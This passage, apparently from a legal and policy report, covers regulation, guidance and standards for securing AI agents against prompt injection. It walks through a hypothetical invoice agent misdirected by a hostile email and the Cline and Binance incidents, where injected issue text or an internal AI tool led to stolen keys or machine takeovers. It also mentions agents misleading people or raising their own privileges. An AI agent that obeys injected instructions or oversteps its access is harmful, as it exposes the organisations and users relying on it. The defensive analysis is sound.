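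The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has applied this rule to a fraud very much like the hostile supplier email. In October 2018 it reported on nine listed companies that had lost nearly $100 million after staff acted on emails from people posing as executives or suppliers. Some of the fake suppliers had simply sent new bank details. The SEC charged none of the companies, but warned all issuers to take such threats into account when designing their accounting controls. A federal judge later limited the rule's reach, holding in the SolarWinds case in 2024 that "internal accounting controls" do not include cybersecurity controls in general. A check on who may change a supplier's bank account and release a payment is much closer to accounting, so the 2018 warning still looks relevant to an agent that does both. (The parent's listing also brings disclosure duties, which are a separate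 matter.)

### Rules for finance, health and federal agencies

Sector rules are more specific about security than Section 5, and several contain wording that covers software as well as people.

| Rule | Who it binds | Wording that reaches an agent |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Part 500 | Banks, insurers and other firms that the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) regulates | "Privileged accounts" include service accounts, which software uses; firms must update their risk assessment after a technology change that materially alters their cyber risk |
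| Federal Safeguards Rule | Non-bank financial firms under the FTC, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers | Firms must restrict access to customer information, test their safeguards, and adjust them after material changes to operations |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Health providers, health insurers and contractors that handle patient data for them | Only "persons or software programs" with access rights may reach electronic patient records |
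| FIPS 200, a standard under the federal information security law | Federal agencies, and contractors that run systems for them | Agencies must limit access to authorised users and "processes acting on behalf of authorized users" |

The HIPAA wording is the clearest, but it also shows the limits of access rules. An agent with permission to read patient records is a software program with access rights, so a hijacked agent that looks up the wrong patient may pass the access check, which is the confused deputy problem again. Other parts of HIPAA address the danger more directly by requiring an organisation to analyse the risks to its patient data, protect the data against improper alteration, and guard against "reasonably anticipated" threats. Since several governments have published warnings about prompt injection, a hospital would struggle to argue that it could not have anticipated an attack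 of this kind. When the US health department proposed a rewrite of the rule in January 2025, it said in the preamble that it expected a risk analysis to cover AI tools that handle patient data. The preamble to a proposal is not binding, but it shows how the department, which enforces the rule, interprets the duty.

In the Safeguards Rule's definition of an "authorized user", "agent" has the old legal sense of a person who acts for someone else, not an AI agent. AI agents are covered by the rule's duties for the firm's systems as a whole. The rule protects only information about individual consumers who obtain financial products for personal use, so an AI agent that deals only with business suppliers would fall outside it.

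New York has gone furthest in linking an existing rule to AI. In October 2024 the DFS sent the firms it regulates a letter on AI and cybersecurity. Alston & Bird describe it as covering both attackers' use of AI and the risks of a firm's own AI systems. The letter discusses AI systems in general and was written before agents were common in finance. Mayer Brown (2024) stress that it imposes no new rules and only explains how to use Part 500 against these risks. But one passage, quoted by Day Pitney, refers to an existing duty: firms need to re-evaluate their programmes and controls at regular intervals, "as required by Part 500". A bank that gives its chatbot a payment tool without updating last year's risk assessment would therefore breach Part 500 itself if the tool materially changes its cyber risk.

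In May 2026 the DFS issued further guidance, this time on how frontier models, the most capable ones, strengthen attackers. According to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), the regulator told firms to consider whether their existing Part 500 programmes were still adequate. Sidley also notes that the DFS has cited earlier industry letters in consent orders, the settlements in which a firm accepts a penalty. A letter can therefore be used as evidence that a firm neglected a duty, even if the letter itself creates none.

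Federal agencies are less free than companies to treat guidance as optional. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes agency heads responsible for providing protection in proportion to the risk, and standing government policy requires agencies to apply NIST's security standards and controls. FIPS 200 also requires agencies to limit authorised users to the types of transactions and functions they are permitted to carry out. For an AI agent, this means the agency should decide which tools the agent may call as well as which systems it may enter.

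A company outside these sectors may still come under state data-security law. New York's SHIELD Act, for example, requires reasonable safeguards from any business that holds certain private information about New York residents, including many types of financial account number. The Act would cover the hypothetical subsidiary's US parent if the parent held such data on its New York staff or customers, but it would not cover an agent whose records concern only European suppliers.

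### What the new frontier-AI laws leave out

The frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois almost certainly do not apply to a company that uses an agent but did not train the model behind it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and a frontier developer as whoever trains it. The heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Even a large company does not become a developer by buying access to a frontier model and connecting it to a payment system.

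SB 53 also addresses much larger harms. Large developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which means the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The definition includes theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but the hypothetical invoice agent would need more than ten years to pay out $1 billion, even if every payment went to a thief. The framework must also cover cybersecurity, mainly to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or alteration.

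New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments-industry publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

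These laws can still help a deployer. The documents that developers publish can help it choose a supplier, and the audits may make the developers' claims more trustworthy. But a good record on catastrophic risk is little evidence of how often a model will follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. A deployer that needs to know this will have to ask for test results or run the tests itself.

### The United Kingdom

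UK data protection law applies to almost any agent that reads email. Article 32 of the UK GDPR imposes essentially the same security duty as its EU counterpart, and UK regulators have already connected that duty with agents. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper by the DRCF, describes a possible cybersecurity or data protection risk if an agent managing an inbox inadvertently shares credentials or confidential emails. The DRCF is a forum of four regulators, including the data protection and financial ones. Its paper is not binding, but it makes it hard for a company to argue that an agent's mistake falls outside Article 32.

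Operators of essential services also come under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. They must manage the risks to the systems "on which their essential service relies". The EU's NIS2 directive is broader, because it also covers systems an operator uses for its own operations. If the invented subsidiary distributed electricity in Britain, the invoice agent might fall outside the Regulations, because a failure in accounts payable would not interrupt the electricity supply. The Regulations would probably apply if the agent had a route from the finance system into the control network.

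The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would amend these Regulations but is not yet law. Its long title refers to systems "used or relied on in connection with" essential activities, which sounds broader than the current duty, but the long title does not itself impose any duty. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and that the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

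The bill would extend the rules to data centre operators and managed service providers, which run IT for other companies. A firm that operates agents inside its clients' systems could well count as a managed service provider. Regulators would also gain power over critical suppliers, but a minister told the Lords, in a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief, that secondary legislation will set those suppliers' duties. That delays the practical effect. In June 2026 Mishcon de Reya expected updated rules in late 2026 or early 2027, while ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a less authoritative source, says they will take substantive effect around 2028. Both could be roughly right, since the Act may come at the first date and the regulations that give it force at the second.

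AI was a late addition to the bill. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the regime against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for instance by having near misses reported. It was also planning how the state should respond when agents cause serious harm. A week later the government tabled an amendment which, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Smith's (2026) *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, on the commentary site UnHerd, argues that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. On either reading, the clause is mostly about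 government powers. Companies that only use agents will not know whether they have any duties under it until the secondary legislation is published.

Operational resilience rules also require banks, insurers and certain other financial firms to identify their important business services, set the maximum tolerable disruption to each, and be able to stay within it. These rules cover an agent if an important service depends on it, as when a bank uses one to process customers' payments. They are meant for failures that interrupt the service, such as an agent that stops working on payday. An agent that quietly sends a few payments to the wrong account may never disrupt the service enough to reach the limit, so the bank would have to check its fraud and data protection duties instead.

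### Singapore and Australia

Singapore has one of the few government texts written specifically for agents. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data from the start, decide where a human must approve an action, and test the agent before and after launch. The framework is voluntary, but the Personal Data Protection Act requires organisations to make "reasonable security arrangements" for the personal data they control. The regulator could therefore still ask an organisation that ignored the framework what arrangements it had made instead.

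The position in Australia is similar. The Australian Cyber Security Centre led the May 2026 joint guidance on agents, which is advisory. The Privacy Act is binding and requires "reasonable steps" to protect personal information. In October 2025 the Federal Court ordered a pathology company, Australian Clinical Labs, to pay A$5.8 million over a data breach, the first civil penalty under the Act. Banks and insurers must also meet the prudential regulator's standard CPS 234, which requires their security capability to match the threats to their information, whatever type of software is involved.

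An earlier Australian case is directly relevant to agents, although it did not involve AI. In 2022 the Federal Court found that RI Advice, a financial services company, had breached its licence obligations by failing to manage cyber risk properly across its network of advisers, who had suffered a string of incidents. The court accepted that it is "not possible to reduce cybersecurity risk to zero", but the company had to reduce it to an acceptable level. The judge relied on technical experts, rather than public expectation, to decide what was adequate.

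### What "reasonable security" means for a flaw nobody can remove

US courts have a formula for this kind of problem. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. (Strictly, one should count only the part of the harm that the precaution would prevent.) Nothing in the formula requires $P$ to reach zero.

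Suppose the invented subsidiary has a clerk telephone each supplier whose bank details have changed before the next payment goes out. With 20 changes a month, ten minutes a call and staff costs of €40 an hour, the calls cost about €133 a month, while a single diverted invoice costs €18,000. If the calls would reliably catch the fraud, they are worth making once the monthly chance of a successful attack exceeds about 0.7%. An owner who admits that no filter can rule out prompt injection will struggle to argue that the chance is lower. The lack of a cure therefore doesn't excuse the owner, but shifts the argument from the quality of the filter to the cheap measures that limit the loss.

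Published guidance may settle which measures those are. The argument is that guidance makes the danger foreseeable and shows which precautions specialists consider practical. An organisation can't plausibly call prompt injection a surprise after national agencies have warned about it. Specialists also largely agree on the basics, so an owner who took none of the basic precautions would need a good explanation. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* summarises a report by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit body, which recommended least privilege and human approval for sensitive actions. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC* report, the UK's cybersecurity agency also called in its August advice for tightly managed access and human oversight, along with logging and a way to shut an agent down quickly.

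A federal court and two states have already used guidance in this way. After hackers stole card details from the hotel group Wyndham, the company argued that the FTC had never told businesses what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015, partly because the FTC had published a guide to data security and a series of complaints against other companies. In 2016 California's attorney general told businesses that failing to adopt all the applicable controls on the Center for Internet Security's standard list amounted to a lack of reasonable security. Ohio gives businesses a defence to certain data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework.

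Guidance is evidence of the standard of care but does not set it. Courts are unlikely to treat the May 2026 advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks as the legal test, because every company with a payment agent would then be negligent, however well it had confined the agent. Much of the other guidance, like the UK's voluntary code of practice on AI security, is too general to decide a close case. For example, a call for "human oversight" does not settle whether a person must approve every payment or only the large ones.

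Courts can also reject a regulator's order for being too vague. In 2018 another federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. The consent orders that cite New York's letters are settlements, so they show what the regulator believes and what firms will accept, but no judge has ruled on the point.

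Following common industry practice does not guarantee protection from liability either. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive the weather forecast, even though few tugs routinely carried one at the time. He reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind in adopting a precaution. A court could likewise find companies careless for letting their AI agents change bank details and pay invoices without verification, even if most companies do the same.

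Courts in many US states and in England restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so an unpaid supplier would usually do better to sue under its contract. That restriction does not apply to regulators. Mishcon de Reya suggest that organisations expecting to answer to a regulator document their decisions and engage in good faith with the available guidance, even in draft. It is probably most useful to record where the organisation departed from the guidance. If the invented subsidiary lets its agent pay small invoices to unchanged accounts without approval, it should write down why, what limit it set and how much it could lose. It should do this before any attack, because the choice will look obvious in hindsight.

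## What government guidance and technical standards ask for

The fullest government text on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies wrote in May 2026. The agencies treat agent security as part of ordinary cybersecurity and want organisations to manage agents within the security frameworks they already use, because an agent is still software running on a network.

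### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege: the agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker steals its credentials and acts in its name.
- Design and configuration: the organisation sets the agent up badly, for example by adding an unvetted component or checking permissions only once.
- Behaviour: the agent takes a harmful shortcut to its goal, misleads people, or follows an attacker's instructions.
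- Structure: a fault in one agent or tool spreads to others that trust its output.
- Accountability: nobody can reconstruct which component caused an action, often because the logs are huge, repetitive and scattered.

One attack can involve several groups of risks. When the hypothetical invoice agent obeys a hostile email, that is a behaviour failure, but the size of the loss depends on the agent's privileges, and weak accountability may delay discovery.

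The agencies illustrate the design group with a customer-support agent that sorts incoming tickets and looks up account information with internal tools. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises that component. Because the agent still relies on permission decisions it stored earlier, the attacker can use sensitive account-management functions that should have required a fresh check for each request. The agent's environment is also poorly separated from neighbouring ones, so the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, reads data without authorisation and manipulates money.

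The scenario is hypothetical, but each mistake in it is familiar from older software. The attack works without deceiving the language model. A privilege review might have kept the component out, a check on every request would have protected the account functions, and better separation would have limited the attacker to support tickets.

### What the six agencies want at each stage

The agencies group their recommendations by stage, from an agent's design to its operation. Those for the design stage are for developers, those for the development stage are for developers and vendors, and those for the last two stages are for vendors and operators. The agencies advise buyers to use the recommendations for the earlier stages as a checklist when choosing a product.

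At the design stage, developers should give every agent its own cryptographic identity and list it in a registry. Other systems should refuse any agent or key not on the list. Developers should also rank the sources of instructions, build in points where a person can interrupt or approve the work, and split functions between separate agents. The agencies want several overlapping safeguards, so that the failure of one does not cause the others to fail.

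For the development stage, the agencies advise developers to attack their own agent in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), filter its inputs and keep a way to return to an earlier version. Developers should also restrict the agent to approved tools in approved versions and ensure that it can never change its own privileges. The agencies say that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and this modest claim is probably right.

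The agencies say organisations deploying an agent should model the threats to it, and point them to lists from OWASP and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Organisations should give the agent limited access at first and expand it only as evaluations justify. The agent should stop and call a person when a situation is uncertain. Organisations should also record who owns the risk and prevent agents from writing to their own logs.

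The agencies want continuous monitoring of a running agent's tool calls, memory and decisions, as well as its final output. The system should check the agent's identity and authority again before each privileged action. A person should approve any high-impact action, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should wait until someone has reviewed it.

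The agencies recommend more than a hundred practices, in no general order of priority. They list "Prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges" alongside a proposal to score agents for reputation and trust, although the ban matters more and is much easier to enforce. A small security team could spend months on the list and still leave a payment tool exposed. The agencies do suggest setting priorities by classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but it would have been better to put that first.

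### The advice to keep to low-risk tasks

The agencies write in their introduction that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Yet they open it by observing that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities. Together, these statements imply that some organisations already use agents in ways the agencies advise against.

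Part of the conflict disappears if the advice is about tasks rather than sectors. An electricity company can use an agent to summarise maintenance manuals without putting the grid at risk. But some conflict remains, because the phrase "mission-critical capabilities" is hard to reconcile with low-risk work.

The agencies' other recommendations suggest that the limit is a cautious default for now. They advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand access gradually, and they explain their caution by saying that standards and testing methods are still immature. They also recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that several agents and a human approve high-stakes ones, which implies that they expect some organisations to use agents for important tasks.

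The agencies do not define "low-risk", and a single label for a whole agent would hide large differences between its actions. For the hypothetical invoice agent, reading an invoice and drafting a payment are fairly low-risk if nothing leaves the system, but changing a supplier's bank details and sending money are not. If the subsidiary lets the agent prepare those two riskier actions and requires a clerk to approve them, it follows the agencies' advice on high-impact actions, although a strict reader could still object that the agent sees sensitive data. If the agent sends money without approval, the subsidiary has departed from the advice under any interpretation.

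### What the model developers recommend

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its brief on 3 June 2026, a few weeks after the six agencies' guidance. Unlike the agencies, it starts from the premise that agents pose security challenges that existing cybersecurity frameworks "were not designed to address". In practice the disagreement is small, because the Forum still recommends those frameworks for the infrastructure around the model. It thinks they fall short for the model and its harness, where failures are harder to predict.

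The Forum therefore divides controls into two kinds. Deterministic controls apply a fixed rule, such as blocking a network connection. Probabilistic controls, such as a classifier trained to spot injected instructions, make an attack less likely to succeed but can miss one. The Forum recommends using both and warns against relying on detection alone. Limits on tools and actions should be outside the agent's reasoning, where manipulated text cannot override them. Because the Forum represents model developers, this position amounts to an admission that their own training does not yet solve the problem.

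The Forum's division of responsibility deserves more caution. The Forum divides the work among developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses, the outside services that agents deal with, and users. It also notes that a failure does more damage when the user has granted more permissions. That is true, but also convenient for companies that sell agents. A user can sensibly limit permissions only if the developer has disclosed how often the agent follows hostile instructions and has provided permissions narrow enough to be useful.

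According to the Forum, many security problems of agents have no standard benchmark or method of adversarial testing. Permissions that expire after each task would reduce risk, but they get in the way of recurring work, which is one of the main reasons people want agents. Human approval can also become an "illusion of oversight" if people click through the requests. This complicates the six agencies' advice, but how much depends on the number of requests. If €18,000 were a typical payment, the invented agent would make about 330 payments a month, or some 15 per working day. A clerk could check that many properly, but would soon stop reading the requests if every tool call for 4,000 emails needed approval.

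### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST has the most extensive programme on agent security, but most of it is still in preparation. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST has left its older documents unchanged, so a search for its publications on the subject now needs both sets of terms.

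NIST's proposed control overlays are the most likely source of concrete requirements. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls, and adapts them to one kind of system. The catalogue already includes least privilege, for example, and an overlay for agents could spell out how that control applies to a tool that edits bank records. NIST proposed five overlays in August 2025, including one for a single agent and one for systems of several agents. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed both as "proposed use cases" in October 2026. The only draft there was an annotated outline about predictive AI, from January, so nobody can yet comply with the agent overlays.

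NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and held a workshop on it the following month. The profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's widely used list of security outcomes, to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. An organisation can use it to find gaps in its overall security programme. It is less useful for deciding what one agent may do, because an outcome such as "access is managed" leaves the organisation to set the limits.

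NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is a programme of work, not a standard. ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the US, describes the initiative's three aims in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026): supporting industry-led standards and US leadership in international bodies, encouraging open-source protocols for agents, and advancing research on agent security and identity. In a February slide for ANSI's 2026 summit, Schlenoff, who also works on standards for a robotics society, wrote that "No consensus standards yet exist for agents".

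Identity is where NIST has said most about practice. Its February concept paper, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), mostly consisted of questions, such as how an organisation should identify an agent and how agents differ from other software. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. A blog post of 27 August, NIST's *Back to the Future*, then used the responses to criticise five habits:

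- People give agents their own passwords, so nobody can tell afterwards who acted.
- Developers give agents long-lived keys, which work for anyone who steals them.
- Organisations grant broader access than the task requires.
- Agents run on an employee's computer under the employee's account and can impersonate the employee.
- Designers ask for human approval so often that people approve without thinking.

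Giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, would remedy most of these problems. The credentials should expire quickly and allow only a narrow set of actions. NIST points out that established protocols already support much of this, such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a program use part of an account without the owner's password. Suppose the invoice agent logs in as a clerk called Maria and changes a bank account. The record will show that Maria did it. If the agent has its own identity, the record will at least identify the agent, and the subsidiary can withdraw its access without locking Maria out.

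However, identity management does little against the hostile supplier email. An agent with a unique name and a key that expires in five minutes can still misdirect €18,000 before the key expires. Several readers who commented on NIST's post similarly objected that a system may verify an agent's identity and approve each of its permissions without detecting that the agent has strayed from its original task. Good identity management therefore supports limits on particular actions but cannot replace them.

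Guidance has come out faster since the summer. In October, Booth (2026) continued the identity series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. That month, NIST and two other US agencies also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, according to Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. On 2 November, NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced findings from a May workshop with more than 400 participants and listed an update of NIST's general incident-response guidelines as future work. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy focused on attacks against agents, with comments due by 18 December.

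None of these texts imposes a requirement on private companies. NIST has not yet settled the scope of its identity project, including whether to build a working demonstration or produce something else. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments received and invites more. An organisation that waits for NIST to finish before securing its agents will leave them unsecured for too long.

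### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a short, general and voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover the life of an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards bodies, used the code as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later for a full European Standard, EN 304 223.

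Both texts list indirect prompt injection among the reasons AI needs its own security rules, but neither is specifically about agents. Their most useful provision for agents requires developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of those permissions. Other provisions require security testing before release, logging, and documentation for tracing changes to the system.

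The code is easier to check than most guidance because it uses "shall" for what anyone claiming to follow it must do and "should" for what it recommends. An auditor can check whether the subsidiary has a risk assessment for the invoice agent's permission to edit bank details. But competent auditors might disagree about whether the agent needs that permission, because that is a matter of judgement.

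### The European and international drafts

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards that support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Their draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282 ("pr" marks a provisional text), is meant to support the duty in Article 15 to withstand attacks. Some commentary confuses it with prEN 18286, a quality-management standard that helps a provider organise its procedures, responsibilities and records, as Article 17 requires. A provider could do all of that well and still have an agent that follows instructions from anyone who emails it.

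The Commission's 2023 request asked for technical and organisational measures against attempts to manipulate an AI system, including attacks on training data and on the trained model. These examples came from the list that later appeared in Article 15, which does not name prompt injection. The request also covers attacks on a system's other digital assets and on its underlying infrastructure, so the drafters could address tools and permissions. Whether they do will matter more to owners of high-risk agents than the Act's general wording.

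ISO/IEC 27090, a draft of which went to international ballot in 2025, offers guidance on security threats and failures in AI systems. It is meant for any organisation that develops or uses such systems, whether or not the law classes them as high-risk. It recommends measures but sets no requirements for certification, so it gives vendors no basis for advertising an agent as "ISO 27090 certified". Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, but that certificate covers the organisation's management system and is not a test of any particular agent.

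### How the texts compare

| Text | Status | Addressed to | Names prompt injection? | Demands limits outside the model? | Can someone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Final advice, May 2026 | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Yes | Yes, including approved tools and human approval | In part; no audit scheme |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Industry advice, June 2026 | Developers, deployers, tool suppliers, outside services and users | Yes | Yes, recommends them | No fixed criteria |
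| NIST agent overlays | Proposed | Organisations that use SP 800-53, above all federal agencies | No agent text yet | No agent text yet | Not yet; SP 800-53 has assessment procedures |
| NIST post on identity | Blog post, August 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents | No | Yes, through narrow and short-lived access | Only item by item |
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Final and voluntary | Mainly developers and operators of AI systems | Yes, the indirect kind | Yes, through minimum permissions | Largely, through the "shall" provisions |
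| prEN 18282 | Draft | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Intended to support conformity assessment |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in 2025 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | No certification; guidance only |

The finished texts agree that an organisation should restrict what an agent can access, not just train or instruct it to behave. Their guidance on how to show that the restrictions are enough is much weaker. None sets a maximum attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The six agencies warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably.

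Some of the recommended controls can be tested with clear results because they concern the software around the model. An auditor can try to make an agent raise its own privileges, or present a key that is missing from the registry and see whether the system refuses it. Establishing that the model will resist the next cleverly worded email is far harder. A buyer who wants something verifiable should therefore choose requirements that can be tested this way, such as "the agent cannot pay an account changed in the last ten days", over promises that the agent is "resilient".

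### How a voluntary text becomes binding

The most direct way is a contract. If the invented subsidiary bought its invoice agent, it could require the vendor to meet the "shall" provisions of EN 304 223, hand over its test results, and never remove the human check on changes of bank details. If an update then removed that check and a thief collected €18,000, the subsidiary would have a claim for breach of contract, although the EU's product liability rules exclude this kind of loss. A clause that promised only "industry best practice" would lead to a long dispute over what that meant. The contract should also give the number and version of the standard, since standards bodies revise their texts. Even a good clause binds only the parties, and software vendors commonly cap their liability, so the buyer should check the cap as carefully as the standard.

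Large buyers can produce the same effect across a market. US federal agencies must already apply NIST's security standards and controls, so a finished agent overlay could soon appear in their requirements for contractors. Suppliers that want federal work would then have to build the controls, and might well sell the same product to other customers. In the EU, public buyers and many utilities can cite a standard in a tender as long as they also accept equivalent solutions. An electricity distributor covered by these rules could ask for an agent that meets EN 304 223 "or equivalent".

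A legal presumption is stronger, but it takes several steps to establish. CEN and CENELEC must finish and adopt prEN 18282, and the Commission must then cite it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a high-risk system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, so a provider may use another method, but it must then demonstrate that the method satisfies the Act, which usually costs more and leaves more room for dispute. If the standards bodies deliver late or inadequate work, the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" that create the same presumption.

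Following EN 304 223 does not give this presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The "EN" means that it is a European Standard, but it would become a harmonised standard under the Act only if it were cited in the Official Journal. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, so its owner would not need a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

The standard can still matter to that owner through the NIS2 directive. Under Article 21, operators must take account of the state of the art and, where applicable, relevant European and international standards when they choose their security measures. EN 304 223 is a European standard on AI security, so a regulator could reasonably ask why the subsidiary had ignored it, even though no rule requires the subsidiary to follow every provision. The six agencies' guidance carries less weight because no EU authority helped write it, but it is good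 evidence of what specialists considered sound practice in May 2026.

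## What real incidents and demonstrated attacks show

Few public reports of attacks on agents describe harm to anyone. In a handful of cases, a company has confirmed that an agent damaged live data or that an intruder exploited an AI tool. In others, investigators found hostile text on websites or inside software but could not tell whether it had ever worked. Many of the best-known reports are demonstrations, in which researchers attack a product that people use and tell the vendor, without harming anyone. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, which is reason enough to fix the flaw, but it doesn't show how often criminals try it.

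### Harm to real victims

The best-documented case of harm that probably began with a prompt injection involves Cline, an open-source coding assistant with millions of users. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort the problem reports that people file on GitHub. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains that anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, that the software pasted the report's title straight into the agent's prompt, and that the agent could run commands and write files. The agent had little direct access to secrets, but it shared temporary storage with the job that built Cline's nightly releases, and that job had the keys for publishing updates. An attacker could therefore start with a report title and, in several steps, send a malicious update to every user.

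Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company, without a useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day. Two days later, Cline told him that it had revoked every old publishing key and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases, but it had deleted the wrong key. On 17 February, somebody used the key that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent, on users' machines. Cline took about eight hours to replace that version.

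Cline admits the unauthorised release, but how the intruder got the key has only been inferred. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly builds from 31 January onwards, before he had published anything. He calls the sorting agent "the most obvious path" but says he can't be certain. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's publicly visible test material and used it against the agent before Khan disclosed the flaw.

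Specialists also disagree about how serious the incident was. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs considers its overall impact low, according to The Hacker News (2026), because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* rejects the "low severity" label, calling the breach "as high as it gets". Plate is right about the damage done, but the attacker did have the power the other investigation describes, since the same key could have delivered real malware. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* gives the only figure for the number of victims, but grith has an interest in a large number because it is about to launch a security product for coding agents.

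The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, did far more harm, but the role of AI in it is harder to establish. Binance published its findings on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft. As Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, the attackers posed as recruiters and got a software engineer to run malicious code on his work computer as an interview assignment. On 20 October they used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, through which they took over the machines of two colleagues on the wallet team. One machine held a token for deploying software, which the attackers used nine days later to start the theft.

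An internal alert about large transfers led Binance to investigate, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. The last unauthorised transfer still came nearly four hours after the first. Binance froze about $2.85 billion in assets, promised to repay its customers, and rebuilt both the AI tool and the controls on who can use it. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies it.

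Commentators disagree about whether AI mattered. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, attributes the hack to "vibe coding" (writing software by instructing an AI). The evidence is an earlier episode in June, when a member of the wallet team who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered program. The same advertisement could have caught someone who wanted that program for any other purpose. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, so the attackers mainly learned who worked on the wallets.

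In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, says the internal tool was the only new element of the attack. The fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permission were all familiar, he says, and "None of it required a model". Segal also calls this the first large incident in which attackers are publicly known to have used a victim's own AI tools. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as "large", because in August 2025 malware hidden in Nx, a set of packages for building software, had already used AI coding tools on developers' computers to search for passwords and keys.

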